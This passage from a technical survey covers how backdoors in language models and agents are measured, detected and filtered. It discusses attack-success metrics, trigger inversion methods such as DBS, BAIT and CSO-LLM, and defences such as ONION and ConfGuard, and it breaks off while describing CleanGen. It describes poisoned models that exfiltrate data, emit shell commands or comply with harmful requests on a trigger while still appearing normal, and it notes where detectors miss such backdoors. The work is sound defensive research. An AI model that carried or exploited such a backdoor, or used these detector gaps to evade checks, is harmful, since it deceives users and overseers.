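Text matching can miss a backdoor completely. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give one fixed refusal sentence when a trigger was present, then trained student models to imitate the teachers' word probabilities on other text. Every student had an ASR of 0% when only answers containing the exact refusal sentence counted, but one student had an ASR of 85.5% when a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

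The students had learned to refuse but rarely repeated the sentence. One replied that it could not write an SQL query containing "BadMagic", the trigger, because that is not valid SQL. Searching for a shorter phrase such as "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and flagged answers that were not refusals.

A judge's accuracy also needs to be checked. Mansurov and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human labels on 50 answers and found 98% agreement. The trigger behind the 85.5% figure consists of common words scattered through the prompt, which makes the prompt ungrammatical. Some replies, such as "I don't understand the question", might therefore have been caused by the wording rather than the backdoor. But the student's base model refused only 1.5% of the same prompts, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the refusals.

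If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the average can be hard to interpret. Das and colleagues have a language model rate negativity from 0 to 10 and convert the rating to a percentage. A result of 50% could mean that every answer is mildly negative, or that half are scathing and half are not negative at all.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which outputs the researchers count. *ToxScreen*, for instance, counts only answers that discuss the targeted public figure. If 20 of 100 triggered answers discuss that person and 18 of those are negative, the ASR is 90%, but it would be 18% if all 100 answers were counted.

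### Producing a payload and achieving its effect

With tool calls, a model can produce the payload and the attack can still fail. Syros and colleagues therefore report an emit rate, the share of triggered runs in which the model emits the payload call, separately from the ASR, which also requires the call to have its intended effect. The two are related by

$$\text{ASR} = \text{emit rate} \times \text{share of emitted payloads that work}.$$

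In unfamiliar repositories, the 4-billion-parameter model with the confidentiality payload and a 25% poison rate emitted the payload in 41.3% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 32.7%, so about one in five emitted payloads failed. The two figures were the same in the other eleven combinations of model, effect and poison rate.

A low emit rate means the model usually did not respond to the trigger. A gap between the emit rate and the ASR means that the model responded but got the command wrong, or that something stopped the command from working. The emit rate matters to defenders even when every attempt fails, because one machine's settings may have caused the failure.

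Syros and colleagues also measure payload accuracy, which compares the emitted command with the intended one position by position. This metric cannot replace testing what the command does, because a 50-character command with one wrong character can be 98% accurate and still send the stolen data to an address that doesn't exist.

A similar gap appears when a model reasons before it answers. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt instead of training a backdoor into the model. On a set of maths problems, GPT-3.5 included the malicious reasoning step in 79.39% of its answers (reported as ASR) but reached the attacker's final answer in only 58.02% (reported as ASRt). A reader comparing the ASR column with another study's could easily mistake the rate of malicious steps for the rate of wrong answers.

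### Payloads that would have appeared anyway

A high ASR is weak evidence of a backdoor if the payload also appears without the trigger. In the same maths test, the poisoned examples cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean questions from 57.25% to 4.58%. Every example in the prompt was poisoned, so the model probably added the malicious step to clean questions too.

The false-trigger rate (FTR) measures this directly. It applies the same success function to K inputs without the trigger:

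$$\text{FTR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} F\big(t_j, M(x_j)\big).$$

This is how Syros and colleagues use the term. Liu and colleagues instead measure how often inputs with a false trigger produce the target. In one of their tests on tweets, a composite attack on a Llama 2 model produced the target 100% of the time with the real trigger and 99% with a false one. For BadNets, an attack with a simpler trigger, the figures were 99% and 10.5%. Ordinary tweets might not have set off either backdoor, so it is worth testing both ordinary inputs and inputs with false triggers.

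Researchers also need to run an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs. Li, Huang and colleagues did this for several payloads in *BackdoorLLM* (2024). The table gives their results for BadNets on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Payload | Unpoisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless request | 0.25% | 0.10% | 92.10% |
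| Give the wrong sentiment label | 51.10% | 47.83% | 100% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% |

The attacker gained almost 92 percentage points on refusals but less than seven on compliance with harmful requests, because the unpoisoned model already complied with most of those requests. The last column doesn't show this difference, so the three attacks look about equally strong there.

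For harmful requests, the trigger raised the poisoned model's rate by 32 points, which measures how much the trigger controls the model. With the trigger present, the poisoned model's rate was seven points higher than the original model's, which measures how much worse the poisoned model is. The first gap is larger because the poisoned model refused more often than the original when the trigger was absent. A third model, fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, would show how much of the change came from ordinary fine-tuning.

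The comparison matters most when the trigger itself could prompt the payload, as with the TrojanSQL trigger that asks to see the database's tables.

### Damage to the rest of the output

A backdoor that is meant to change one field of a command should leave the other fields correct. Researchers can check this by counting:

$$\text{preservation} = \frac{\text{untouched parts that are still correct}}{\text{all untouched parts}}.$$

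"Untouched" means the parts the payload map π leaves unchanged. A program can do the counting for a query or a JSON object, but people or another model have to judge running text.

Feng and colleagues check whether an agent still completes the user's task in triggered runs. In one attack, a coding agent using GPT-4o mini did what the attacker wanted in 98.01% of triggered runs. It still completed the user's task in 56.74% of them, close to its normal 58.95%, so users would have had little reason for suspicion. The attack poisoned the agent's stored memory, not the model's weights, but the check works equally well for trained backdoors.

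The same check can show that a success rule is weak. Another memory attack, on a question-answering agent that used GPT-5 mini, had an ASR of 93.48%, but the agent still answered correctly in 57.38% of the triggered runs. These figures add up to about 151%, so at least half of the runs counted as both a successful attack and a correct answer. The attack was meant to cause wrong answers, so the ASR must measure something else.

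### Why BLEU and ROUGE can miss a changed word

Evaluations should measure clean performance with the metric that suits the task, such as entity F1 for tagging or, for database queries, the share that return the correct result. But the usual metrics for translations and summaries often miss small changes in meaning.

Suppose a 20-word translation matches the reference except for one word near the middle, where a payment of 5,000 euros has become 50,000. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words.

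| Length of run | Runs in the sentence | Runs with the changed word | Share that still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20 | 1 | 95.0% |
| 2 words | 19 | 2 | 89.5% |
| 3 words | 18 | 3 | 83.3% |
| 4 words | 17 | 4 | 76.5% |

When the two sentences have the same length, BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares:

$$(0.950 \times 0.895 \times 0.833 \times 0.765)^{1/4} \approx 0.858.$$

On the usual scale, the score falls from 100 to about 86, while ROUGE-1, which counts single words, falls only to 95. Replacing any other word near the middle with a harmless synonym would lower both scores by the same amount, so a reader can't tell from either score that the sum is wrong.

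The change is even harder to notice in a score for a whole test set. If a backdoor changes one word in 1% of clean translations and the rest are perfect, BLEU for the set falls by only 0.14 points and ROUGE-1 by 0.05. Real translations score far below 100, so the drop would be smaller, about 0.04 points at a BLEU score of 28. Chen and colleagues measured drops of 0.02 to 0.15 points on clean translations. Such small drops are good evidence that the backdoor preserved general translation quality, but they cannot rule out a false-trigger rate of around 1%.

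A judge that scores meaning could help. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) attacks models that write code comments. It counts an attack as successful if the comment contains the attacker's web address, and it uses a separate language model to rate the accuracy and completeness of clean comments from 0 to 1. An average rating could still hide a few serious errors, so researchers should also search the clean outputs for the payload.

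A language model can do many tasks, so its score on the attacked task doesn't show whether the backdoor has harmed its performance on others. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) backdoored models for one classification task and then tested them on other tasks, including translation. Accuracy on the attacked task usually rose because the models had trained on it. On the other tasks, most models kept at least 75% of their original performance, but a loss of up to a quarter could be noticeable.

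### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

As in the coding-agent study, a backdoor that works on familiar tasks may often fail on unfamiliar ones.

ASR can depend on a prompt's wording as well as its subject. Kandpal and colleagues poisoned models using one prompt that asked for a sentiment label, then tested them with 12 other wordings. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had an ASR above 90% with all 12, while the smaller models' ASR varied more. Prompts that gave higher accuracy on clean text also tended to give a higher ASR, so testing with a single poor prompt could underestimate the danger to users who have found a better one.

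### What a study should report

At a minimum, a study should apply one success rule to four sets of outputs, from the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one, each with and without the trigger. It should also give:

- the exact success rule, with an example of an output that only just fails;
- the number of inputs tested and any runs left out, such as those where an agent never encountered the trigger;
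- both the emit rate and the rate of intended effects, if other software executes the output;
- the share of untouched parts that stayed correct under the trigger;
- clean performance on the task's own metric, and on other tasks if the model is a general one;
- results on inputs unlike the training data, and on inputs that resemble the trigger;
- the poison rate with its base, and the number of training runs.

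The number of inputs tested matters most when the measured false-trigger rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, a test of 100 clean inputs would still produce no false triggers about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean inputs.

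## Finding a backdoor in a trained model

Someone who downloads a model usually has its weights and some ordinary inputs, but neither the training data nor the trigger. Since ordinary inputs seldom contain a rare trigger, many detectors search for an input that makes the model misbehave in a suspiciously consistent way. This method is called trigger inversion.

### Searching for a classifier's trigger

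Suppose a defender wants to check a sentiment classifier and has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. The defender picks a label to test, such as "positive", adds a candidate trigger z to every negative review, and measures how far the model moves towards "positive". Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, use this score:

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(s_i \mid x_i, z) - p(t \mid x_i, z)\big],$$

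where t is the label under test, $s_i$ is the correct label of review $x_i$, and N is the number of reviews. The score is 1 if the model stays certain of the correct labels and −1 if it becomes certain of t. The defender keeps changing z to lower the score, then repeats the search for every other label. If a short phrase can push almost every review to one label, and no such phrase exists for the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

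Choosing the next candidate phrase z is difficult. One current model family has a vocabulary of over 150,000 tokens, which gives more than three quadrillion three-token phrases. A search on images can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the score improves, but words can't be adjusted this way. Two methods from the TrojAI programme solve this with weighted mixtures of words, much like the pseudo-words that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used to spin summaries.

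The first, DBS, gives each token i a number $a_i$ and converts these numbers into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}.$$

The candidate trigger is a weighted average of all the token vectors, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread. For two tokens with a = 2 and a = 1, the weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 the first token gets almost all the weight. A low temperature yields a real token, but a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a poor one. DBS therefore varies T to compare broad mixtures early and settle on real tokens later.

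PICCOLO searches over mixtures of whole words. It takes the most likely words from the search and checks whether the model's decision depends unusually strongly on any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, roughly half of them poisoned. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

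### More targets than anyone can test

The search has to run once for each possible target, and outputs with parts have far more of these.

| Output | Possible targets |
|---|---|
| One of K labels | K |
| One of four entity types changed to another | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| A span in a 384-token passage | 384 × 385 / 2 = 73,920 |
| Ten tokens of text from a 50,000-token vocabulary | 50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ |

Li and colleagues timed DBS on a sentiment model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a scan took eight minutes, or about four minutes per label. At that speed, testing every span in a single passage would take about 205 days. Searching for a fixed span would also be the wrong approach, because tokens 40 to 42 are different words in the next passage. The backdoor follows a rule that stays the same across passages, such as "return the trigger" or "report that there is no answer".

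A defender who can guess the rule has a much easier task. According to *PerD*, most of the poisoned question-answering models in TrojAI's January 2022 round returned "no answer" when the trigger was present. A detector built for that round could check one target instead of 73,920.

### Scores on taggers and question-answering models

The table shows the ROC-AUC of two teams' inversion methods in four TrojAI rounds. The Purdue team developed PICCOLO and DBS.

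| Round | Purdue | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Entity recognition, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| All three tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Backdoors in small models with structured outputs were thus about as easy to detect as those in sentiment classifiers. (The final report labels the January 2022 round "Summarization", but its models did the three tasks above.) However, conditions were favourable because the teams could tune their detectors on clean and poisoned models that NIST had built in the same way as the test models. Someone checking a single downloaded model has no such collection. Reese and colleagues also warn that detectors easily overfit to one round.

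Detection accuracy also varies widely between triggers, which the average score doesn't show. For the entity round, Reese and colleagues compared the 16 better detectors' accuracy on models with and without each trigger setting. Their group sizes show that the "without" groups include the clean models, which the detectors judged correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 77% for poisoned models. The last column below excludes the clean models to make the comparison fairer.

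| Trigger setting | Accuracy with it | Without it, as published | Without it, poisoned models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word trigger recorded as "word1" | 47.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Single character | 78.5% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Local | 74.0% | 88.2% | 79.5% |

One kind of word trigger caused a large share of the misses. Local triggers, which change only the name beside them, were harder to detect than global ones. The gap was about 6 percentage points, rather than the published 14. The final report also lists character triggers as harder, but they were no harder than other triggers when clean models are excluded. The number of triggers and entity types made no difference.

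Phrase triggers were harder to detect in later rounds. In September 2021, the detectors recognised 90.9% of question-answering models with word triggers but 76.7% of those with phrase triggers, perhaps because an inversion method has to find several words at once to reproduce a phrase. In January 2022, the detectors recognised only 32.1% of the taggers with one type of phrase trigger. By the August 2023 round, the trigger settings no longer affected accuracy, and the better detectors averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.935.

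### Using every label in a sentence

*PerD* detects poisoned models without searching for the trigger. It adds an extra token to clean text and measures how much the model's confidence in its output falls. It collects many of these measurements into a histogram, and a second classifier learns to distinguish the histograms of poisoned models from those of clean ones.

The number of measurements depends on the output format. A sentiment model gives one measurement per review, and NIST supplied only 40 reviews per model, so the researchers added 1,000 from a public dataset. A tagger gives one per word. The 80 texts that NIST supplied with each tagger were enough without added data, especially since the researchers moved the extra token through each sentence and measured the five or so words around it at each position. For question answering, they again needed public data, and they measured only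 the model's confidence in "no answer".

| Task | Models | Mean ROC-AUC in cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 60 | 0.73 |
| Entity recognition | 54 | 0.78 |
| Question answering | 96 | 0.90 |

The extra labels reduced the amount of data needed, but taggers were still not the easiest models to check. Detection may have worked better on question-answering models because the detector looked directly at the usual payload. All these figures are rough, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each of three architectures, with 18 taggers per architecture and four models in each final validation set. A random extra token worked better than one chosen by optimisation, which suggests that the method does not depend on getting close to the real trigger.

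### Searching for the output first

A defender cannot search for a trigger for each of 10⁴⁷ possible targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the target without knowing the trigger.

Suppose the payload is "Visit our site for a free gift". BAIT gives the model a set of unrelated questions and starts each answer with the same token. If the token is "Visit", a clean model continues in different ways, depending on the question. A poisoned model is likely to continue with "our site for a free gift" every time. BAIT averages the next-token probabilities over N questions and picks the highest:

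$$y_k = \arg\max_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(v \mid x_i, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1}).$$

The search then adds this token to every answer and repeats the step. If the probabilities stay high, it has probably found a payload. It follows several candidates at each step because a small set of questions gives only a rough average. It starts once from each token in the vocabulary, so it tries 50,000 starts instead of 10⁴⁷ targets.

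This works because training does little to make the later words of a fixed text depend on the trigger. The model needs the trigger to predict "Visit", since nothing else in the input predicts that word, but it can then predict "our" from "Visit" alone and "site" from "Visit our". The TrojAI model that completed "mercury laboratory thermometer" from its first word had memorised its trigger in the same way.

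Another TrojAI team measured this memorisation directly. For a text that begins with x and continues with y, its score is

$$\text{MS}(x, y) = P(x, y)\,\log\frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

The fraction equals P(y | x) / P(y), which is how many times more likely the continuation y becomes once the model has seen the beginning x. If "laboratory thermometer" normally has a probability of one in a million but follows "mercury" 90% of the time, the fraction is 900,000. If it follows "mercury" 0.1% of the time, the fraction is 1,000. The team had each model generate text and flagged models that produced sequences with very high scores.

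Both methods had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models. If half of the round's 12 models were poisoned, random scores would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but 12 models are too few to measure how often a method fails. The larger tests of BAIT are more informative. Reese and colleagues describe 125 models, including three closed ones that the researchers poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the published total as 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for older methods, including DBS, that the researchers had adapted to search for a trigger and a target together.

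### Payloads that change with the input

BAIT needs a payload that repeats. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a chat model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains "SUDO". Each answer is specific to its request, so there is no common text to find, and BAIT classified the model as clean. Only one model was tested, but the failure is expected given BAIT's design.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a short-answer example in which a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. The model normally answers Lima, but when the trigger is present it agrees with the user. The payload is a rule about the input, so the wrong answer changes with each question. The paper looks for the trigger in the fine-tuned weights, which avoids having to guess the payload.

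BAIT also missed the length-triggered backdoors that Wen and colleagues built, possibly because the payload was short and not because of the length trigger. The models they scanned had the same 90-token threshold as their news classifiers, whose payload is one label. If the scanned models were those classifiers, the payload had few or no tokens after the first for BAIT to follow.

In TrojAI's October 2024 round on instruction-following models, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. By then the TrojAI team had apparently switched from fixed phrases to payloads such as advertisements tailored to the question. The models and training data changed too, so the new payloads may not explain the whole drop in ROC-AUC from 1.00.

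### Backdoors that often fail

An attacker does not always need a reliable backdoor. One that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts. It might also leave a fainter mark on the model. Reese and colleagues tested this with models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors were too weak.

For question answering, every detector that teams had submitted to the August 2023 round by March 2024 was rerun on models with weak backdoors. These models had fallen below that round's F1 threshold, most of them far below it, but the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. A detector that did well on strong backdoors was not especially likely to do badly on weak ones.

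The four best detectors for language models in the April 2024 round all scored 1.00. When they were run on 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than chance. A backdoor counted as weak if its attack success rate was below 95%, so some of these may still have worked most of the time. A perfect score on reliable backdoors therefore gives little assurance that a detector will find slightly less reliable ones.

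### Reading the model's internal state

A defender who already knows the trigger can ask another question, which is whether the model's internal state shows that the backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues tested this on 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed target texts. They recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each input, then calculated

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{active}} - \bar{h}_{\text{inactive}},$$

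the difference between the average vector when the backdoor was active and the average when it was not. For a new input with vector h, a high value of w · h indicates an active backdoor. This is a linear probe. To make sure the probe was not just recognising the trigger's last word, they also trained it with clean inputs that ended in that word.

| Position of the target text in training | Mean ROC-AUC of the best layer |
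|---|---|
| Directly after the trigger | 0.998 |
| At a random point after the trigger | 0.865 |

Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, so the trigger is usually detectable long before the model chooses a word. The signal is weaker when the target text can come later, possibly because the model does not have to prepare for it at the last input token. The figures are slightly too high because they use whichever layer did best on the test data.

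The random position is closer to what happens in many structured outputs. A text-to-SQL model, for example, writes several correct words before it reaches the condition that the backdoor changes. A probe might work better if it read the model's state just before the condition, but no one appears to have tried this on queries.

These probes cannot replace inversion, because a defender needs the trigger to train them. They are more useful for recognising a known trigger while a model runs. In a separate experiment, Reese and colleagues looked for a backdoor without labelled examples. They broke down the internal states of a poisoned question-answering model into 16,384 features per layer, hoping that one would respond to its trigger, "playfully". The differences they found also appeared with a harmless word, "talkative", so they could not identify a backdoor feature.

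### Words that work as triggers in any model

Inversion can also fail with only two labels, because ordinary words can act like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes even a classifier with no backdoor towards "positive". A search for the most effective trigger finds many such words and may never reach the real one.

Li and colleagues deal with this by looking at how a candidate changes the model's internal state. Let φ be the internal vector for an input, x a negative review and x′ a positive one. They calculate

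$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\varphi(x, z) - \varphi(x),\; \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\big),$$

where the cosine is close to 1 if the two changes point the same way. "Magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive one, so its C is high. A backdoor trigger reaches the label by another route. The search then minimises M + λC, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The table shows two single-token candidates for a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", at λ = 50.

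| Token | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank by M + 50C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

At this setting the penalty largely determines the ranking, since M can vary by at most 2. The method identifies the trigger more by whether a candidate changes the label for an unnatural reason than by how much it changes the label.

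One version of CSO-LLM builds the trigger from real tokens. It scores about 58,000 single tokens, keeps the best 20, tries adding every token to each of them at every position, and keeps the best 20 again. For three tokens, this takes about 5.9 million trials per label, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for trying every combination. The search relies on part of the trigger having some effect on its own. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was true in the earlier experiments, where the search found "seriously", then "Tell seriously", and in some models the whole phrase. The other version optimises token vectors directly, which is much faster but does not recover the words.

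The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics. There were ten clean models and ten poisoned ones for each of four combinations of trigger and poisoning method.

| Method | Poisoned models detected, out of 10 | Clean models wrongly flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 9 to 10 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, token vectors | 8 to 10 | 2 |
| DBS | 2 to 5 | 9 |
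| PICCOLO | 0 to 1 | 0 |

PICCOLO had done well in TrojAI, so a detector's score on one collection of models is a poor guide to its score on another. The version of CSO-LLM that recovers the trigger words took more than 23 hours on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels. Both versions of CSO-LLM also missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty rules out such words. That attack was less precise, since other words of praise typically flipped the labels of 42% of reviews.

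### What carries over to queries and tool calls

Li and colleagues tested only models that choose from a fixed list of one-token labels. They expect the method to extend to a fixed list of longer responses, but leave free text to future work. *ICLScan* notes that most defences for language models target classification.

Some structured outputs are choices from a short list. The robot in the left-turn study had four commands, and a coding agent has a small set of tools. A defender could treat each command or tool as a label and search for phrases that make the model choose it when the input doesn't call for it. The text inside a shell command can be almost anything, so a defender can't list every possible command as a label. But Syros and colleagues used one fixed command per backdoor, which is the kind of payload BAIT is designed to find.

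A tool-call schema would complicate BAIT's search. Once any model, clean or poisoned, has begun a tool call, the field names and brackets are almost certain to follow, whatever the user asked. BAIT could flag this predictable text as a payload unless it scored only the values or compared the model with a clean one. The prompts used in the scan would also have to resemble the harness's own, since a backdoor that requires a particular tool stays inactive without it.

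Neither approach suits a payload like TrojanSQL's, which adds to the condition of the correct query. The added text differs between databases, so BAIT has little fixed text to follow, and the target is not on any list. A defender could instead search for phrases that make queries return too many rows, but would have to rule out phrases such as "from every branch", which legitimately return more rows, just as "magnificent" legitimately makes a review more positive. That would need something like the CSO penalty, based on examples of questions that ask for more rows. The search would also have to run each query to count the rows, and the count provides no gradient to guide the next guess.

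BAIT found fixed payloads without searching for the trigger. Reese and colleagues, who call large language models a "security crisis", are therefore too sweeping about such payloads when they conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. Their conclusion fits the October 2024 round much better. The programme's evaluations did not cover agents, reasoning models or models much larger than seven billion parameters, so they provide no detection scores for the systems that now make most tool calls.

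## Stopping poisoned data and triggered outputs

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still filter the training data, inspect each input, watch the output as the model writes it, limit what the output can do, or retrain the model. Researchers designed most of these defences for labels or fixed text, and several work less well when the payload changes one part of an otherwise correct output.

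### Filtering the training data

The simplest filters count words. Suppose half of 1,000 film reviews are positive, and a rare word appears in 20 reviews that are all labelled "positive". This would happen by chance about one time in a million, so the word is probably a trigger. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter called BKI, which looks for frequent words with an unusually strong influence on the model and removes every example that contains them.

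Suppose the output in each of 20 poisoned text-to-SQL examples is the correct query with a wider condition. All 20 queries are different, so the trigger is not linked to any single output. A filter could count fragments of queries instead, but the defender would have to guess what the payload looks like. The filter could also flag every example whose output differs from a trusted model's answer, but it would then flag correct examples that the trusted model gets wrong.

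Another option is to examine how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of the model's output layer for one training example at a time:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top},$$

where T is the number of tokens, $p_t$ holds the model's predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token and $h_t$ is the model's internal vector. They then measure how evenly the change spreads over 16 independent directions. If $r_j$ is the share in direction j, the score is

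$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j \log r_j,$$

which is 0 for a single direction and 1 for an even spread. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones, so the filter removes those above a threshold.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four triggers, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero in each. On one dataset, more than 40% of the examples the filter removed were clean, but removing them barely affected accuracy.

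However, every payload was the same text added to the answer, an invitation to click a link. Each token contributes at most one direction to G. If the training loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can score at most 0.25, while a 14-token answer can reach 0.95. The filter may therefore be detecting long answers rather than poison. Testing it on SQL queries of similar length, some with a changed condition, would help show which it detects.

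*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) describes a filter that clusters training examples by their gradients and discards the smaller cluster, assuming that poisoned examples are the minority. The main TrojanSQL training set had more poisoned examples than clean ones, so this filter could have discarded the clean data. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned more than half of the data, the clustering filters' F1 fell to 50% or less, while their own filter averaged 98.8%.

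### Deleting words from the input

ONION works on inputs to a finished model. A language model, GPT-2, measures the perplexity of the whole sentence, $p_0$, and its perplexity without word i, $p_i$. The suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

A stray group of letters makes a sentence much less predictable, so deleting it sharply lowers the sentence's perplexity. ONION deletes every word whose removal lowers perplexity by more than a threshold and passes on the rest.

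Qi and colleagues tested the defense on sentiment, offensive language and news topics. It cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by only about one point. In one test on film reviews, it deleted an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, from each ordinary sentence.

But rare words are often the names and values that a structured output has to copy. If ONION deletes "Kirkwall" from "Which titles does the Kirkwall branch have?", a text-to-SQL model may drop the condition and write a query that returns every title, which is the same damage the attack would do. Deleting a name also prevents a tagger from labelling it and a span model from pointing to it.

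In question-answering tests by Zhao and colleagues, ONION similarly lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, and the ASR stayed above 80% in 11 of the 16 tests. ONION also misses triggers that read naturally. Chen and colleagues found that it missed most of the poisoned sentences in their translation attack, which used a surname as the trigger.

A safer design would use ONION only to raise an alarm and leave the input unchanged.

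### Comparing outputs before and after a small change

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, use the output as well as the input. Their simpler method has three steps:

1. Generate an output for the original input.
2. Delete one word or paraphrase the input, and generate again.
3. Compare the meanings of the two outputs, and treat a large difference as a sign of a trigger.

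The method suits translation, where a small change in the source should make little difference to the output. In conversation, a harmless change can produce a completely different reply. One chatbot answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?", so the method would wrongly flag the question.

Their second method trains a reversed model on clean data to predict the input from the output. "David" and "John" are equally good clues that someone asked for a name, whereas an unrelated malicious sentence is a poor clue to the question. If x and y are the original input and output, and x′ and y′ are the changed ones, the score is

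$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\big|,$$

where |x| is the length of the input. When the score is high, the defence modifies the input and generates a new output. The table gives results for triggers made of rare inserted words, using the smaller of two translation datasets.

| Method | Triggers found, translation | False alarms, translation | Triggers found, conversation | False alarms, conversation |
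|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 95% | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| Delete a word, compare outputs | 97% | 2% | 96% | 21% |
| Paraphrase, compare outputs | 97% | 4% | 93% | 18% |
| Reversed model | 98% | 1% | 97% | 2% |

The reversed model's advantage was larger when the trigger was a sentence structure. In translation, it found 93% of these triggers with 4% false alarms, while ONION found 58% with 47% false alarms. The paper reports a detection rate of only 3% for the same trigger in conversation, but this is probably a misprint, because the defence suppressed the malicious replies about as well as it did for other triggers.

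The translation payload was a fixed four-word sentence, which gives almost no clue to the source. A small edit would be harder to catch. If a translation changed 5,000 euros to 50,000, and this lowered the reversed model's probability for "5,000" from 0.9 to 0.001, the score for a 20-word sentence would rise by only 0.34. An unrelated payload that lowered the probability of every word from 0.5 to 0.01 would score 3.9. Using the largest drop for any single word, instead of the average, might work better for structured outputs.

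### Watching for unusual confidence

Defences can also act while the model generates text. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags an output when the model gives its most likely token a probability above 0.99 more than ten times in a row. A model trained on the same payload thousands of times can reproduce it with near certainty, whereas ordinary text has points where several continuations are plausible.

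ConfGuard was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two multiple-choice datasets and one of ordinary chat. The attacks used five kinds of trigger and a fixed shell command as the payload. ConfGuard caught 97% to 99% of the payloads on average, with false alarms on 2% to 8% of clean inputs. It added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

The false alarm rate varied widely, reaching 60% in one test with a Qwen model and a different payload. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had been trained on similar questions and therefore gave its ordinary answers with high confidence. Their method also needs enough poisoned data to make the model overconfident. On the same multiple-choice dataset, the detection rate approached 100% only when about 15% of the training data was poisoned.

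JSON would probably cause many more false alarms. Once a model has started a command with a fixed schema, the brackets, quotation marks and field names can easily run to more than ten tokens in a row, each with only one sensible choice. SQL is less rigid because the choice of columns and values interrupts the predictable parts. The ConfGuard experiments did not include JSON or SQL as normal output, so the false-alarm rate for either is unknown. They also stopped each response at 50 tokens, and a longer output gives the alarm more chances to go off.

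One remedy would be to count only the values and ignore tokens that the schema dictates. But a command to turn left may differ from a command to move forward by only a few tokens, too few to set off the alarm. The method is better suited to long fixed payloads, such as the shell commands in the Kerkoporta attack on coding agents.

### Comparing the model with another one

CleanGen compares each token's probability with the probability from a second model, called the reference. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, define the suspicion score as

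$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}.$$

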